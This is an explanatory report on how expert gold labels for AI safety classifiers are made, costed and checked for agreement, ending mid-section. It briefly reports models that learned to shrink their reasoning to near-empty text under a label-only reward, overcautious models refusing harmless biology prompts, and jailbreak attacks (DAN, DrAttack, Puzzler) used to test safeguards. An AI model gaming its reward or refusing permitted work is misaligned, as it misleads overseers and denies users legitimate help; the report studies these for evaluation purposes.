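# Expert labels for safety classifiers: how they are made, what they cost and how far they can be trusted

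## What safety classifiers are and why they need expert labels

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a piece of content breaks a given safety policy. The content may be a user's request to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or a post on a social network. The policy is a written set of rules for what counts as a violation, including exceptions and edge cases, and it can be long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted about 3,000 words of moderation policy at the social network Bluesky, 9,400 at X, 10,600 at TikTok and 26,300 at Meta.

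The response to a classifier's flag varies widely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, runs a small model over conversations on Claude.ai to detect possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including fictional scenarios on those themes. When the model flags a conversation, a banner appears with helplines and other sources of human support. A false alarm does little more than show the user an unneeded banner.

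Bluesky uses a commercial classifier from a company called Hive to put warning labels on posts. The classifier scores each posted image for 128 classes of content, and fixed rules turn those scores into labels. A self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the "self-harm" label, and a sexual-activity score of 0.90 or more triggers "porn". An image that scores 0.95 for self-harm doesn't get the "self-harm" label, even if the violation would be obvious to a person. Bluesky relies on human moderators for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

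### Two kinds of classifier

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two freely downloadable models, contrasts an older kind of safety classifier with a newer one. To build the older kind, developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, then train a model to tell the two groups apart. The model is never given the policy itself. It learns whatever patterns separate the two groups, and if the labels are good, those patterns match the policy fairly well. Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run, but adapting it to a new policy is slow because it has to be retrained.

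A policy-reading model is a language model that receives the policy text with each item and reasons from that text to a verdict. The gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. A video game forum could give the model its own rules about discussing cheats, then rewrite them the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI recommends this approach when harms are changing quickly, the domain is nuanced, or a developer has too few examples to train on. The developer can also read the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented material that does not reflect the policy the model was given.

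Other developers have since released models of this type. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small model that takes a safety concern as a plain-language question and returns a single continuous score. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, 2026) describes one that handles images and 12 languages and can follow custom policies. Such models can still misapply a policy given in the prompt. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Shieldstral the full Bluesky policy, it flagged 34% of a random sample of posts, while human labelers had judged 2.7% of the sample to be violations.

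OpenAI found that the older kind of classifier, when trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples, can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every item also takes a lot of compute, and in some of OpenAI's launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. OpenAI therefore combines the two. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers tuned to miss very little select content for closer review, and an internal policy-reading model called Safety Reasoner then examines it.

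### Counting a classifier's errors

Four measures of a classifier's performance can be calculated from one table of counts. The example uses the 1,000 Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues drew at random, and the results of the best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.5 with the complete policy in its prompt. The counts were calculated from the published rates and rounded.

| | Breaks the policy | Does not break it | Total |
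|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 958 | 967 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all content that breaks the policy, here 27 of 1,000, or 2.7%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, 18 of 33, or 55%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, 18 of 27, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable content that it flags, 15 of 973, or about 1.5%.

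Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is close to useless at this prevalence, because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 97.3%, only slightly below the model's 97.6%.

Nearly half of the flags are wrong, even with a false positive rate of only 1.5%, because acceptable posts outnumber violations by 36 to 1. Suppose violations were ten times rarer and the model kept the same recall and false positive rate. Among 10,000 posts it would again catch 18 of 27 violations, but it would now raise about 154 false alarms, and precision would fall to roughly 10%. A precision figure therefore applies only to a particular mix of content. Bluesky's deployed system flagged very few of the random posts. Its precision was 100% but its recall was 12%, so it caught about three violations and missed the rest.

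To fill in such a table, someone first has to decide which column each post belongs in. Two of the paper's co-authors did this independently, using Bluesky's official label definitions. They initially disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 posts, which is more than the number finally judged to be violations. They settled 21 of the disagreements by discussion, and a third annotator decided the other ten. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that none of the three annotators was an expert moderator.

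### What gold labels are for

A gold set is a collection of items with labels that experts have set or confirmed and that developers treat as correct. Both kinds of classifier depend on such labels.

The most obvious use of labels is training. The older kind of classifier learns the policy only from labels, so if the labelers consistently misread an exception, the model learns the misreading. A model that reads the policy text directly can also depend on labels for its training. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it when its verdicts matched correct judgments from human experts, so the experts' reading of the policy shaped how the model interprets policies in general.

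Many classifiers return a score, and developers also need labels to choose the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025), the score is the estimated probability that an item violates the policy, and the model flags the item if that probability is at least the threshold, τ. Lowering τ catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. To set τ, developers run the classifier on a labeled validation set, try different values, and keep one that meets their target for precision or recall. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) use labeled posts to tune many thresholds. Their system classifies a new post by looking up similar past cases, and each stored case has its own threshold for how close a match must be.

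With good labels, a company can work out how many misses and false alarms each classifier setting would produce, but it still has to decide which errors to accept. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it accepted that its biology classifiers would block many legitimate questions and pass them to a less capable model, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It runs such checks on every user request to the Fable models and is still working to reduce the false alarms.

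Scoring a classifier also requires labels. OpenAI tested its models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the gold labels under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. A mismatch usually means that the model misread a policy, but it can also mean that the gold label is wrong, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

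A gold set can give misleading results even when every label in it is right. To test a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) confirmed that the classifier's scores aligned with the expected labels. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas nuclear conversations of any sort are rare in real use. The test had too few benign prompts to rule out a false positive rate of 1%, which would be a serious problem on real traffic. After deployment, the classifier did flag harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East. Anthropic caught those errors with a second tool that reviews flagged conversations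 together.

### Correct relative to a policy

Liu and colleagues point out that content moderation has no "safety compiler" to check a model's reasoning. Programmers, by contrast, can run a compiler on their code, and doctors can check a cancer test against a biopsy or what later happens to the patient. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model mainly for reaching the right final label, the reward could not check its reasoning. The model's explanations shrank from around 250 words to fewer than 50, and ended up as near-empty text followed by "true" or "false".

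The same difficulty applies to the label itself. A computer can check whether a model's verdict matches the label, but it has no independent way to check whether the label is correct, because the correct label is the one that the policy, properly read, requires.

This makes every label relative to a policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) based the training method in *CoPE* on this point. They wrote strict and permissive policies on the same subject and labeled the same content under each, so that identical posts carried opposite labels. One hate speech policy might prohibit microaggressions against many groups, while another prohibits only violent threats against a few. A post can break the first and comply with the second, so it has no true label until a policy is specified. Platforms run into this whenever they revise their rules. At Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also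 known as RedNote, 20 expert moderators labeled 50,000 posts for content that sets men and women against each other. Lu and colleagues report that a policy revision then changed the labels of 10,000 of them. The old labels had been correct under the old policy.

Labels are still not arbitrary, because under a fixed policy many verdicts are plainly wrong. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that careful drafting can make a policy so definite that independent readers nearly always reach the same conclusion. But they succeeded while leaving out criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, and they concede that highly subjective categories may never become definite enough. Many real policies rely on such criteria and categories.

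One of the Bluesky posts was a crude sexual insult aimed at Christ and at the reader. One model labeled it intolerance, as an attack on Christians, and another labeled it rudeness. Majumdar and colleagues asked two people which model had made the better decision. One person accepted both labels and the other preferred "intolerance". The policy contains both categories, and its text doesn't determine which one applies.

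### Who sets the labels

When a policy's wording doesn't settle a case, somebody needs the authority to decide what it means. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) arranges the people and machines that label content in a "Pyramid of Truth". Policy experts, at the top, write the policy and have the final word on its meaning. Subject-matter experts, on the next level, are highly trained specialists who label to the policy experts' standard. Lead reviewers are below them and oversee the large workforce at the base, which is made up of average reviewers, who are trained but not expert, and increasingly of language models and other automated systems. "Subject-matter expert" can also mean a professional who judges within their own field, as the NNSA's staff did for nuclear weapons.

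Labelers lower in the pyramid are trusted less, but an organization can afford more labels from them. Liu and colleagues report that policy makers at Meta label only a few hundred representative examples and then train expert reviewers to continue. Average reviewers handle far more cases. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that platforms largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion, and give them black-and-white rules and directions on when to pass a case upward. When a case arises that the rules did not foresee, a policy expert decides what the rules will mean from then on.

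Hiring more average reviewers makes up only part of the difference. On Pinterest's gold set for adult content, the majority vote of three non-expert reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer. Voting corrects occasional lapses of attention but not errors that all three reviewers share. Tian and colleagues therefore measure reliability (how consistently labelers label the same items) separately from correctness (how closely the labels match what the policy is meant to say). Reviewers who have all misunderstood the same exception will agree with one another, so the mistake shows up only when someone compares their labels with those of a person who knows what the exception was for.

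Organizations therefore reserve their few experts for a small gold set and measure all other reviewers and models against it, so many judgments depend on a few labels. How do experts choose and label the items, how closely do they agree, and why do they disagree even after long training? How far can a few wrong gold labels distort a classifier's score? Does relabeling the items bring the labels closer to the policy, or only closer to the model under test? Policies and people's readings of them change, so how long does a label stay valid, and what does it cost to replace? A newer question, and the hardest, is whose judgment can still serve as the standard if a model comes to apply a policy better than the average reviewer does.

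## How a gold set is built

Most gold sets are built in the same steps. The policy's writers draft the rules, label some examples themselves, and use those examples to train and test reviewers. Someone chooses the items, several people label them independently, and a person or group with more authority settles disagreements. The organization then publishes a dated version of the set, tied to one version of the policy. Pinterest, whose system Tian and colleagues described in February 2026, automates much of this process but leaves the labeling to subject-matter experts.

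### Writing the policy

The policy team has to turn a general aim, such as protecting teenagers from harmful body ideals, into rules that a stranger could apply to a particular post. At Pinterest, public community guidelines state the broad principles, and staff develop them into detailed internal policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues use a fixed format with a definition of the harm, lists of violations and exceptions, and some borderline examples.

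Even experienced teams often struggle to draft a policy, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), because it takes both subject knowledge and a deep knowledge of AI. A badly drafted policy leaves gaps, produces inconsistent decisions or blocks too much. The outside organizations Common Sense Media and everyone.ai helped OpenAI set the scope and refine the edge cases of six ready-made policies it was releasing for models that take a written policy as input.

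People can disagree about what the rules are before they label any posts. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text, two trained experts independently broke the published policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit, TikTok and other platforms into individual rules and the relations between them. A third expert had to decide where one rule ended and the next began.

### Seed examples and reviewer training

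The policy's writers next label real items themselves. Their labels show reviewers what the wording means in practice, and an item the writers find hard to label usually points to an unfinished rule. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage at Forum AI, which builds expert-based tests of AI systems. The test case was AI news reporting, but the procedure also applies to safety. Senior practitioners judged AI answers and explained their reasoning in interviews. A small internal group turned the transcripts into draft standards and revised them against concrete examples until outside experts could apply them consistently.

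Forum AI also tests candidates before they join a panel. They work through some cases it has already scored and some that are ambiguous, and it judges how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is rather than whether they reach the expected answer.

Reviewers then usually practice on a shared batch and compare results. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health conversations, clinicians did this twice, with 10 conversations and then 20. The practice brought their ratings closer together, but some disagreements remained.

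A small pilot can make the rules look clearer than they are. Two raters in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) began with a pilot of 19 items about mental health chatbots. They agreed on all 19 for a rule called "non-reinforcement", but only three of those were positive cases. They then disagreed on nine of the remaining 75.

Training can also hide a fault in the policy. Reviewers who have discussed a rule with its author know things that aren't in the text, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the text is clear. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) left out training for this reason. The psychiatrist Jungjin Kim wrote a rubric for rating suicide risk in posts and labeled all 516 of them. Two psychiatrists from the same hospital department then worked from the written rubric alone, with no practice items, to test whether it made sense to a clinician who had not helped write it. An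 organization that wants both good labels and a test of its wording would need to train only some of its reviewers.

### Choosing what to label

Pinterest draws candidates for its gold set from several streams, including user reports and the samples it takes to estimate prevalence. Its experts can label only a small part of this material, and much of it resembles items they have already labeled. Tian and colleagues therefore use a model to find what the set is missing.

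The system represents each image as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. A model built from many small decision trees learns to predict, from the embedding alone, whether an image belongs to the existing gold set. It outputs a propensity score, *p*, which is higher the more the image resembles those the experts have already labeled.

The system is then more likely to select candidates with low scores. If the chance of selection is proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the score, a candidate with a score of 0.05 is ten times as likely to reach the experts as one with a score of 0.5. The experts label the batch, the new items are added to the gold set, and the enlarged set guides the next round.

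This finds unfamiliar pictures, but these only partly overlap with unfamiliar policy problems, so Pinterest still needs people who know where its policy is weak. Suppose an adult content policy makes an exception for medical images. Two nearly identical photographs could fall on opposite sides of that exception, but once one was in the set, the model would rate the other as familiar. A very strange image may also be obviously harmless.

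### Coverage and divergence

Two measures describe the finished set. For the first, semantic coverage, another model sorts image embeddings into 256 broad clusters of visual content. Coverage is the share of those clusters that appear in the gold set at least once:

coverage = clusters present in the gold set / 256

A set with items from 192 of the 256 clusters has 75% coverage. One item is enough to count a cluster as covered, so 256 well-chosen images could reach 100% even if all of them were easy cases. Tian and colleagues say that their adult content set has wide coverage and a good balance of violations and acceptable items, but they give no coverage figure for it.

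The other measure, distributional divergence, compares how often each cluster occurs in the gold set and in live traffic. Let G be the gold set's distribution over the 256 clusters, P the distribution in production, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(G, P) = ½ KL(G‖M) + ½ KL(P‖M), where KL(A‖M) = Σ A(c) log₂ [A(c) / M(c)]

and the sum runs over the clusters c. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no cluster in common. As a simplified example, imagine only two clusters. If live traffic splits 98% to 2% between them and the gold set splits 50% to 50%, the divergence is about 0.26.

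Pinterest wants high coverage but doesn't try to bring divergence down to zero, because it deliberately collects a larger share of rare content and edge cases than live traffic contains. The divergence figure measures how much the set differs from that traffic.

### Why the mix is wrong on purpose

Labeling a representative gold set would waste most of the experts' time, because violations are rare. Majumdar and colleagues found a prevalence of 2.7% in their random Bluesky sample. At that rate, finding 500 violations would mean labeling about 18,500 posts, and people would agree at once about nearly all of them. The study's two labelers disagreed on 163 items in a subset of moderated posts, 120 in a subset of "near-moderated" posts and none in a subset of safe posts. Most of the disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats.

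When a gold set concentrates on hard cases, its scores no longer measure live performance. Precision can be far too high because it depends on how common violations are. A classifier that catches 450 of a gold set's 500 violations and wrongly flags 25 of its 500 acceptable items has a precision of 95%. At Bluesky's prevalence, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 33%.

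Even 33% may be far off, because recall and the false positive rate depend on which items the curators chose and may be different on live traffic. If the curators picked acceptable items that look like violations, the classifier will raise fewer false alarms on ordinary posts than it did on the test. Recall could be higher or lower than on the test, because many live violations are easier to detect than the ones in the set, but some may use tricks that no curator has seen. To estimate live performance, an organization also has to label a random sample of live traffic.

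OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of chatbot behavior on conversations chosen because existing models were not yet handling them well, and notes that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A hard set like this is still useful for comparing two systems.

### Labeling independently

Each reviewer should label an item without seeing anyone else's answer. Otherwise the second label is partly a copy of the first, and agreement between them means little. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), one psychologist and two counselors or therapists independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations. They did not know which chatbot they were rating, so its reputation could not affect their ratings.

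A model's answer can influence a reviewer just as a colleague's can. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts AI security incidents into categories, using a gold set of 1,200 incidents. The reviewer labeled each incident from its text alone, then saw the votes of three models before making a final decision. If the votes had come first, the reviewer might have accepted a plausible mistake, and the classifier would have scored well for making the same mistake. The reviewer can still abandon a correct answer after seeing the votes, but keeping both answers makes it possible to count how often that happens.

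If reviewers record notes with their verdicts, an adjudicator can tell whether two people who disagree read the rule differently or one of them missed a sentence. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* noted which criteria applied, how well the chatbot had met them, and which turns of the conversation mattered. Forum AI's raters write a short rationale.

### Settling disagreements

Adjudication turns conflicting labels into one label per item. It should also produce a list of problems with the policy. Majumdar and colleagues used their discussions of the random posts to refine the guidelines, then applied them to the other subsets. All 283 disagreements in the moderated and near-moderated subsets went to a third annotator, so one person's reading decided each of those labels.

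Forum AI's procedure has more stages. A senior expert decides each disputed item, and if the same standard keeps causing disputes, the team rewrites the definition or changes the rating scale. When reasonable experts understand a clear standard and still disagree deeply, Goldfarb and colleagues send the case to a larger group of experts working from the same guidelines. If that group can't agree either, the majority decides.

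A majority vote gives the developer a usable label, but the label looks as certain as a unanimous one. A classifier that sides with the minority on a four-to-three split loses as much credit as one that misses an explicit threat. Publishing the vote count with the label would let users of the set treat the two errors differently.

The organization can also keep only the items on which experts agree. This gives cleaner labels but can remove the cases on which a classifier most needs testing.

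### Publishing a dated version

At Pinterest, every label refers to a specific version of the policy. That version cannot be changed, and neither can a published version of the gold set. When new labels arrive, the system publishes a new version of the gold set, recalculates coverage and divergence, and scores the human reviewers and models against it.

Fixed versions of a gold set make a change in score easier to explain. Pinterest periodically runs the same model with the same prompt on the same old version of the set. Neither the content nor the instructions have changed, so a significantly different score points to a technical fault, such as a bug in the pipeline. A drop that appears only on newly added items suggests that the content has changed. If the policy changes, experts have to relabel the set. OpenAI cautions that scores from its older system cards are generally not comparable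 with new ones, because the policies, graders and datasets have all changed.

Forum AI aims to keep 65% of its test prompts the same from one cycle to the next and replaces the others as the subject develops. It locks this stable core before each evaluation and keeps the prompts private so that AI companies can't tune their models to them. It also freezes the written standards before tuning its automated judge. Engineers may then change the judge to match the experts' labels, but they may not reinterpret the labels to get a better match.

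### Writing the policy and the labels together

In the process so far, the policy comes first and the labels follow. Chakrabarti and colleagues developed both at once when they built the training data for CoPE, their small policy-reading model. They call the method "binocular labeling", and it works like this:

1. The team writes a policy by hand.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites the policy in wording that is as different as possible but has the same meaning. People lightly correct the result.
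3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same collection of content twice, once under each wording.
4. People set aside every item whose two labels match. They review only the mismatches, and choose the label that is more faithful to the original policy.
5. The team rewrites the original policy to remove the ambiguities that the mismatches revealed, then repeats the process from step 2.

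The loop stops when the two sets of labels match with an F1 above 0.9. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated here with one set of labels as the reference for the other. People then correct the remaining discrepancies to produce the final labels.

The method is based on the idea that a clear rule should produce the same label however it is worded. If a small change of wording flips a label, the policy is probably unclear on that case. The team could therefore spend its time on doubtful items and leave most of the content to the tool. In some subject areas, the team had roughly 15 to 25 versions of the policy, including the strict and permissive variants.

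The weak point is step 4. If SafetyKit misapplies an exception in the same way under both wordings, the labels match, no person looks at the item, and the error enters the gold set. The stopping rule has a similar problem. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that a policy is clear enough for their purposes when human readers reach an F1 of at least 0.9 with one another, but the loop measures how well one tool's labels agree with each other, and the sentences that confuse people may not be the ones that cause GPT-4 to label inconsistently.

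Pinterest couldn't simply adopt this method for its own rules. Low agreement among its reviewers also triggers a review of the policy or the training, but the policy has to express what Pinterest wants to allow. CoPE could change a rule because it was hard to apply. Its aim was to have clear policies that contradicted one another, and the paper calls it "immaterial to the training process" whether any of them would be a wise rule for a real platform.

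### When the expertise is professional

Reviewers can learn a nudity policy in training, but training on a biology policy won't enable a layperson to judge whether a laboratory tip would help someone grow a dangerous virus. AI laboratories therefore recruit people who already know the field. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) reports that trainers with master's degrees and PhDs in biology helped to create and validate its evaluation data, while outside specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism helped to shape its policies. Most people who are good at breaking a model's safeguards can't judge how harmful a biological answer is, and most biologists have little experience of breaking safeguards, so OpenAI puts the two groups together in teams for its most sophisticated tests.

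It also saves the specialists for questions that need them. The system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports separate tests for the two stages of its biology check, a fast classifier followed by a reasoning model. The fast classifier only has to recognize biology. OpenAI tested it on synthetically labeled content resembling live traffic and set the threshold to catch at least 95% of the biology content. Biology experts labeled the reasoning model's test items by hand and calibrated their labels against one another's.

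Those items included borderline cases and successful attacks that an earlier version of the reasoning model had missed. On this set the model had a recall of 84% and a precision of 65%. Because the set includes these selected cases, the 16% miss rate is not an estimate of how much dangerous biology gets past the model in live use. The set is also a poor basis for comparing the two versions, because it was built partly from the earlier one's failures.

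The nonprofit SecureBio reversed the usual order for its benchmark of biology questions, described in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). The team defined the categories first, then had 15 specialists with PhDs write 542 prompts by hand to fit them. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The team then checked which topics, biological agents and styles of question were missing, and the experts wrote more prompts to fill the gaps. This step serves the same purpose as Pinterest's propensity model, except that the experts write the missing items instead of searching for them.

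Of the prompts, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, which a model should refuse to give to the general public. Another 149 cover research that a verified scientist may ask about but an ordinary user may not. The other 144 are harmless, though some are deliberately close to the boundary. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that when overcautious models refused a harmless prompt, it was most often one of these borderline ones, so a set with only obviously harmless prompts would have missed most of these refusals.

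In mental health, researchers have recruited clinicians in different ways. Six clinicians employed by the company Spring Health trained together before rating the 90 suicide-risk conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a Microsoft study, used 27 doctors in the UK and the US, hired through specialist job advertisements on Prolific, a platform for finding research participants. An automated judge had already scored the chatbot responses on a ten-level safety scale, and the researchers chose 375 exchanges spread across all ten levels. This guaranteed a range of severity, but the doctors saw only a few dozen responses that the judge had scored as safe, so they had few chances to find harmful ones among them.

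The doctors gave ratings on a slider from 1, "Safe and appropriate", to 10, "Clearly harmful". They had to rely much more on their own sense of good care than they would with a written list of violations and exceptions. If one doctor chooses 3 and another chooses 8, an adjudicator has no written rule to cite in deciding between them.

A detailed rubric again requires a policy author, and in a small field the same person may do several jobs. Kim wrote the suicide-risk rubric in *Beyond the Flag*, labeled every post, and also wrote the clinical instructions given to the models under test. The study acknowledges that the rubric, labels and instructions are therefore not independent. A model that follows the instructions well may score highly because it has learned one psychiatrist's way of judging risk. The labels from the two colleagues are the only check on whether others would judge the posts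 the same way.

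## How agreement between labelers is measured

The simplest way to compare two labelers is by their raw agreement, the share of items they label the same way. The two people who labeled the random Bluesky posts disagreed on 31 of 1,000, so their raw agreement was 96.9%. A high figure does not by itself show that they labeled carefully, because two people who approved every post without reading it would have agreed on all 1,000.

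### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which Pinterest uses to compare its labelers, corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each labeler flagged as many items as they actually did but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

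Suppose two reviewers label 1,000 items. Each flags 20, and 10 of those are the same items.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer does not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Their raw agreement is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. If they had placed their flags at random, both would have flagged an item 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02) and both would have passed it 96.04% of the time (0.98 × 0.98). Chance agreement is therefore 96.08%, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49.

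Now suppose half the items are violations. Each reviewer flags 500, and they again disagree on 20 items. Raw agreement is still 98%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.48 / 0.5, or 0.96.

The lower figure reflects a real problem. When one reviewer in the first example flags an item, the other has flagged it only half the time, compared with 98% of the time in the second example. Raw agreement hides this difference because most of it comes from the 970 items that neither reviewer flagged. But a kappa based on so few violations can also change substantially when only a few labels change. If the first pair had agreed on 15 flags instead of 10, their kappa would have been 0.74.

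### More than two labelers

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people who have labeled the same items. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement in larger groups. Every item must have the same number of labels, but different people can label different items.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on each item as the share of pairs of labels that match. If three people label an item and split two to one, one of the three pairs matches, so agreement is 1/3. The average over all items replaces p_o. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of the whole collection, so if 10% of all labels are "violation" and 90% are "no violation", it is 0.1² + 0.9², or 0.82.

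*HateCheck* (2020), a collection of test cases for hate speech classifiers, used this measure. Its developers trained ten annotators and gave each about 2,000 of the 3,901 cases, so every case received five labels. Fleiss' kappa was 0.93. The developers had generated cases from templates and had a label in mind for each, so the answers were clearer than they are for most posts from a live platform. At least four of the five annotators chose the intended label on 99.4% of the cases.

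Krippendorff's alpha handles messier data. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole collection. Alpha works with any number of labelers, even when some items have more labels than others. On a ten-point harm scale like the one the doctors used in Microsoft's chatbot study, it can also count ratings of 3 and 8 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 3 and 4. The basic forms of Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa would count both pairs as equal disagreements.

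Alpha also falls when one labeler is consistently stricter than the others. If one person always rates posts one point higher than another person does, their ratings are perfectly correlated, but they don't agree. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) chose alpha because it treats labelers as interchangeable and makes no allowance for personal leanings. Its participants judged tweets about the European refugee crisis, and alpha was only 0.18 to 0.29. Training may help, though agreement can stay modest. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.56 for toxicity after three rounds of annotator training, and lists earlier datasets with values from 0.46 to 0.64.

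### Rare violations and the 0.8 rule

The effect in the worked example also appears in published safety data. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged nine sets of chatbot responses under a safety policy from the industry group MLCommons. Most of the prompts were attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards. The table shows the sets for three attacks, each with 100 responses.

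| Attack | Unanimous labels | Fleiss' kappa | Estimated share of the less common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 0.527 | 6% |
| DrAttack | 87% | 0.826 | 47% |
| Puzzler | 64% | 0.475 | 35% |

The annotators agreed more often on the DAN responses than on the DrAttack ones, yet kappa was much lower for DAN. The last column, which is calculated from the other two by assuming that all three annotators labeled every response, shows a likely reason. For DAN, 8% of the responses had a two-to-one split, so about 5.3% of all pairs of labels disagreed. A kappa of 0.527 means that this observed disagreement was 47.3% of the disagreement expected by chance, which was therefore about 11.3%. Two labels with shares of 6% and 94% would produce that much chance disagreement. The DrAttack labels were almost evenly divided between safe and unsafe, so much more disagreement was expected by chance.

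A kappa means little without that background. For example, the Puzzler set's kappa is close to DAN's, although the annotators disagreed on 36 of the Puzzler responses and only eight of the DAN responses.

Kappa is undefined when every label is the same, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. This seems to have happened in two of the nine sets. The annotators were unanimous on both, and the classifiers' published scores imply that one set was entirely safe and the other entirely unsafe. Suleymanov and colleagues give both sets a kappa of 1.000 and include them in their average of 0.786. Without these two sets, the average is 0.725.

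This makes a rule such as "kappa must be above 0.8" hard to apply. If each of two reviewers flags half of 1,000 items, the rule allows just under 100 disagreements. If each flags 2%, it allows fewer than eight.

The same reviewers can pass a kappa threshold on one set and fail it on another. Suppose two reviewers each catch 95% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable items, and their mistakes are independent. Their kappa would be about 0.89 on a gold set where half the items are violations, but about 0.62 on live traffic with 2% violations, even with the same error rates. Curators also fill real gold sets with difficult cases, which lowers agreement and further complicates the comparison.

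A kappa threshold is therefore useful mainly for comparing groups of reviewers on the same items, or on sets with a similar mix. Anyone who publishes a kappa should also publish the counts behind it. In the first worked example, "each reviewer flagged 20 items, and 10 were the same" is easier to interpret than "98% agreement" or "a kappa of 0.49".

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) found no clear standard for good agreement and no consensus on which measure to use. The study reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. One earlier review had counted 22 published measures, many of them mathematically equivalent. Several interviewees knew that high agreement didn't guarantee correct labels, but still felt they needed it for others to accept their data. In research on hate speech, *An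 Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) found that studies argue for different thresholds and that many report no agreement score.

### When labelers agree on the wrong answer

All of these measures compare labelers with one another, so they measure reliability. They can reveal mistakes, but they can't establish that the labels are correct. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the reviewers who disagreed on 20 of 1,000 items made at least 20 mistakes between them. They may have made more, because both could have been wrong on any of the 980 items where they agreed.

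Tian and colleagues score labelers against Pinterest's gold set using precision, recall and informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate. A reviewer who flags everything or nothing has an informedness of 0. Unlike kappa, informedness doesn't change with prevalence as long as recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

Pinterest looks at reliability and correctness together to help decide what to fix. If reviewers agree with one another but not with the gold set, the whole group needs retraining on the part of the policy they misread. If reviewers disagree with one another, the likely cause is an unclear policy or poor training.

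Overall scores can still hide a misreading that reviewers share. Suppose a test of 1,000 items includes ten medical images that an adult content policy allows, and two reviewers who don't know about this exception flag all ten. If they label everything else correctly, their kappa is 1 and their accuracy is 99%. The problem becomes obvious only when someone scores the medical images separately and finds all ten labeled wrong.

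Misjudging the cause of disagreement can also be unfair to the labelers. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many people's work and refusing to pay them. If the instructions were unclear, new workers would have had the same trouble.

The gold labels may also be the ones at fault, so somebody has to look at the disputed items before ordering any retraining.

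### One labeler, twice

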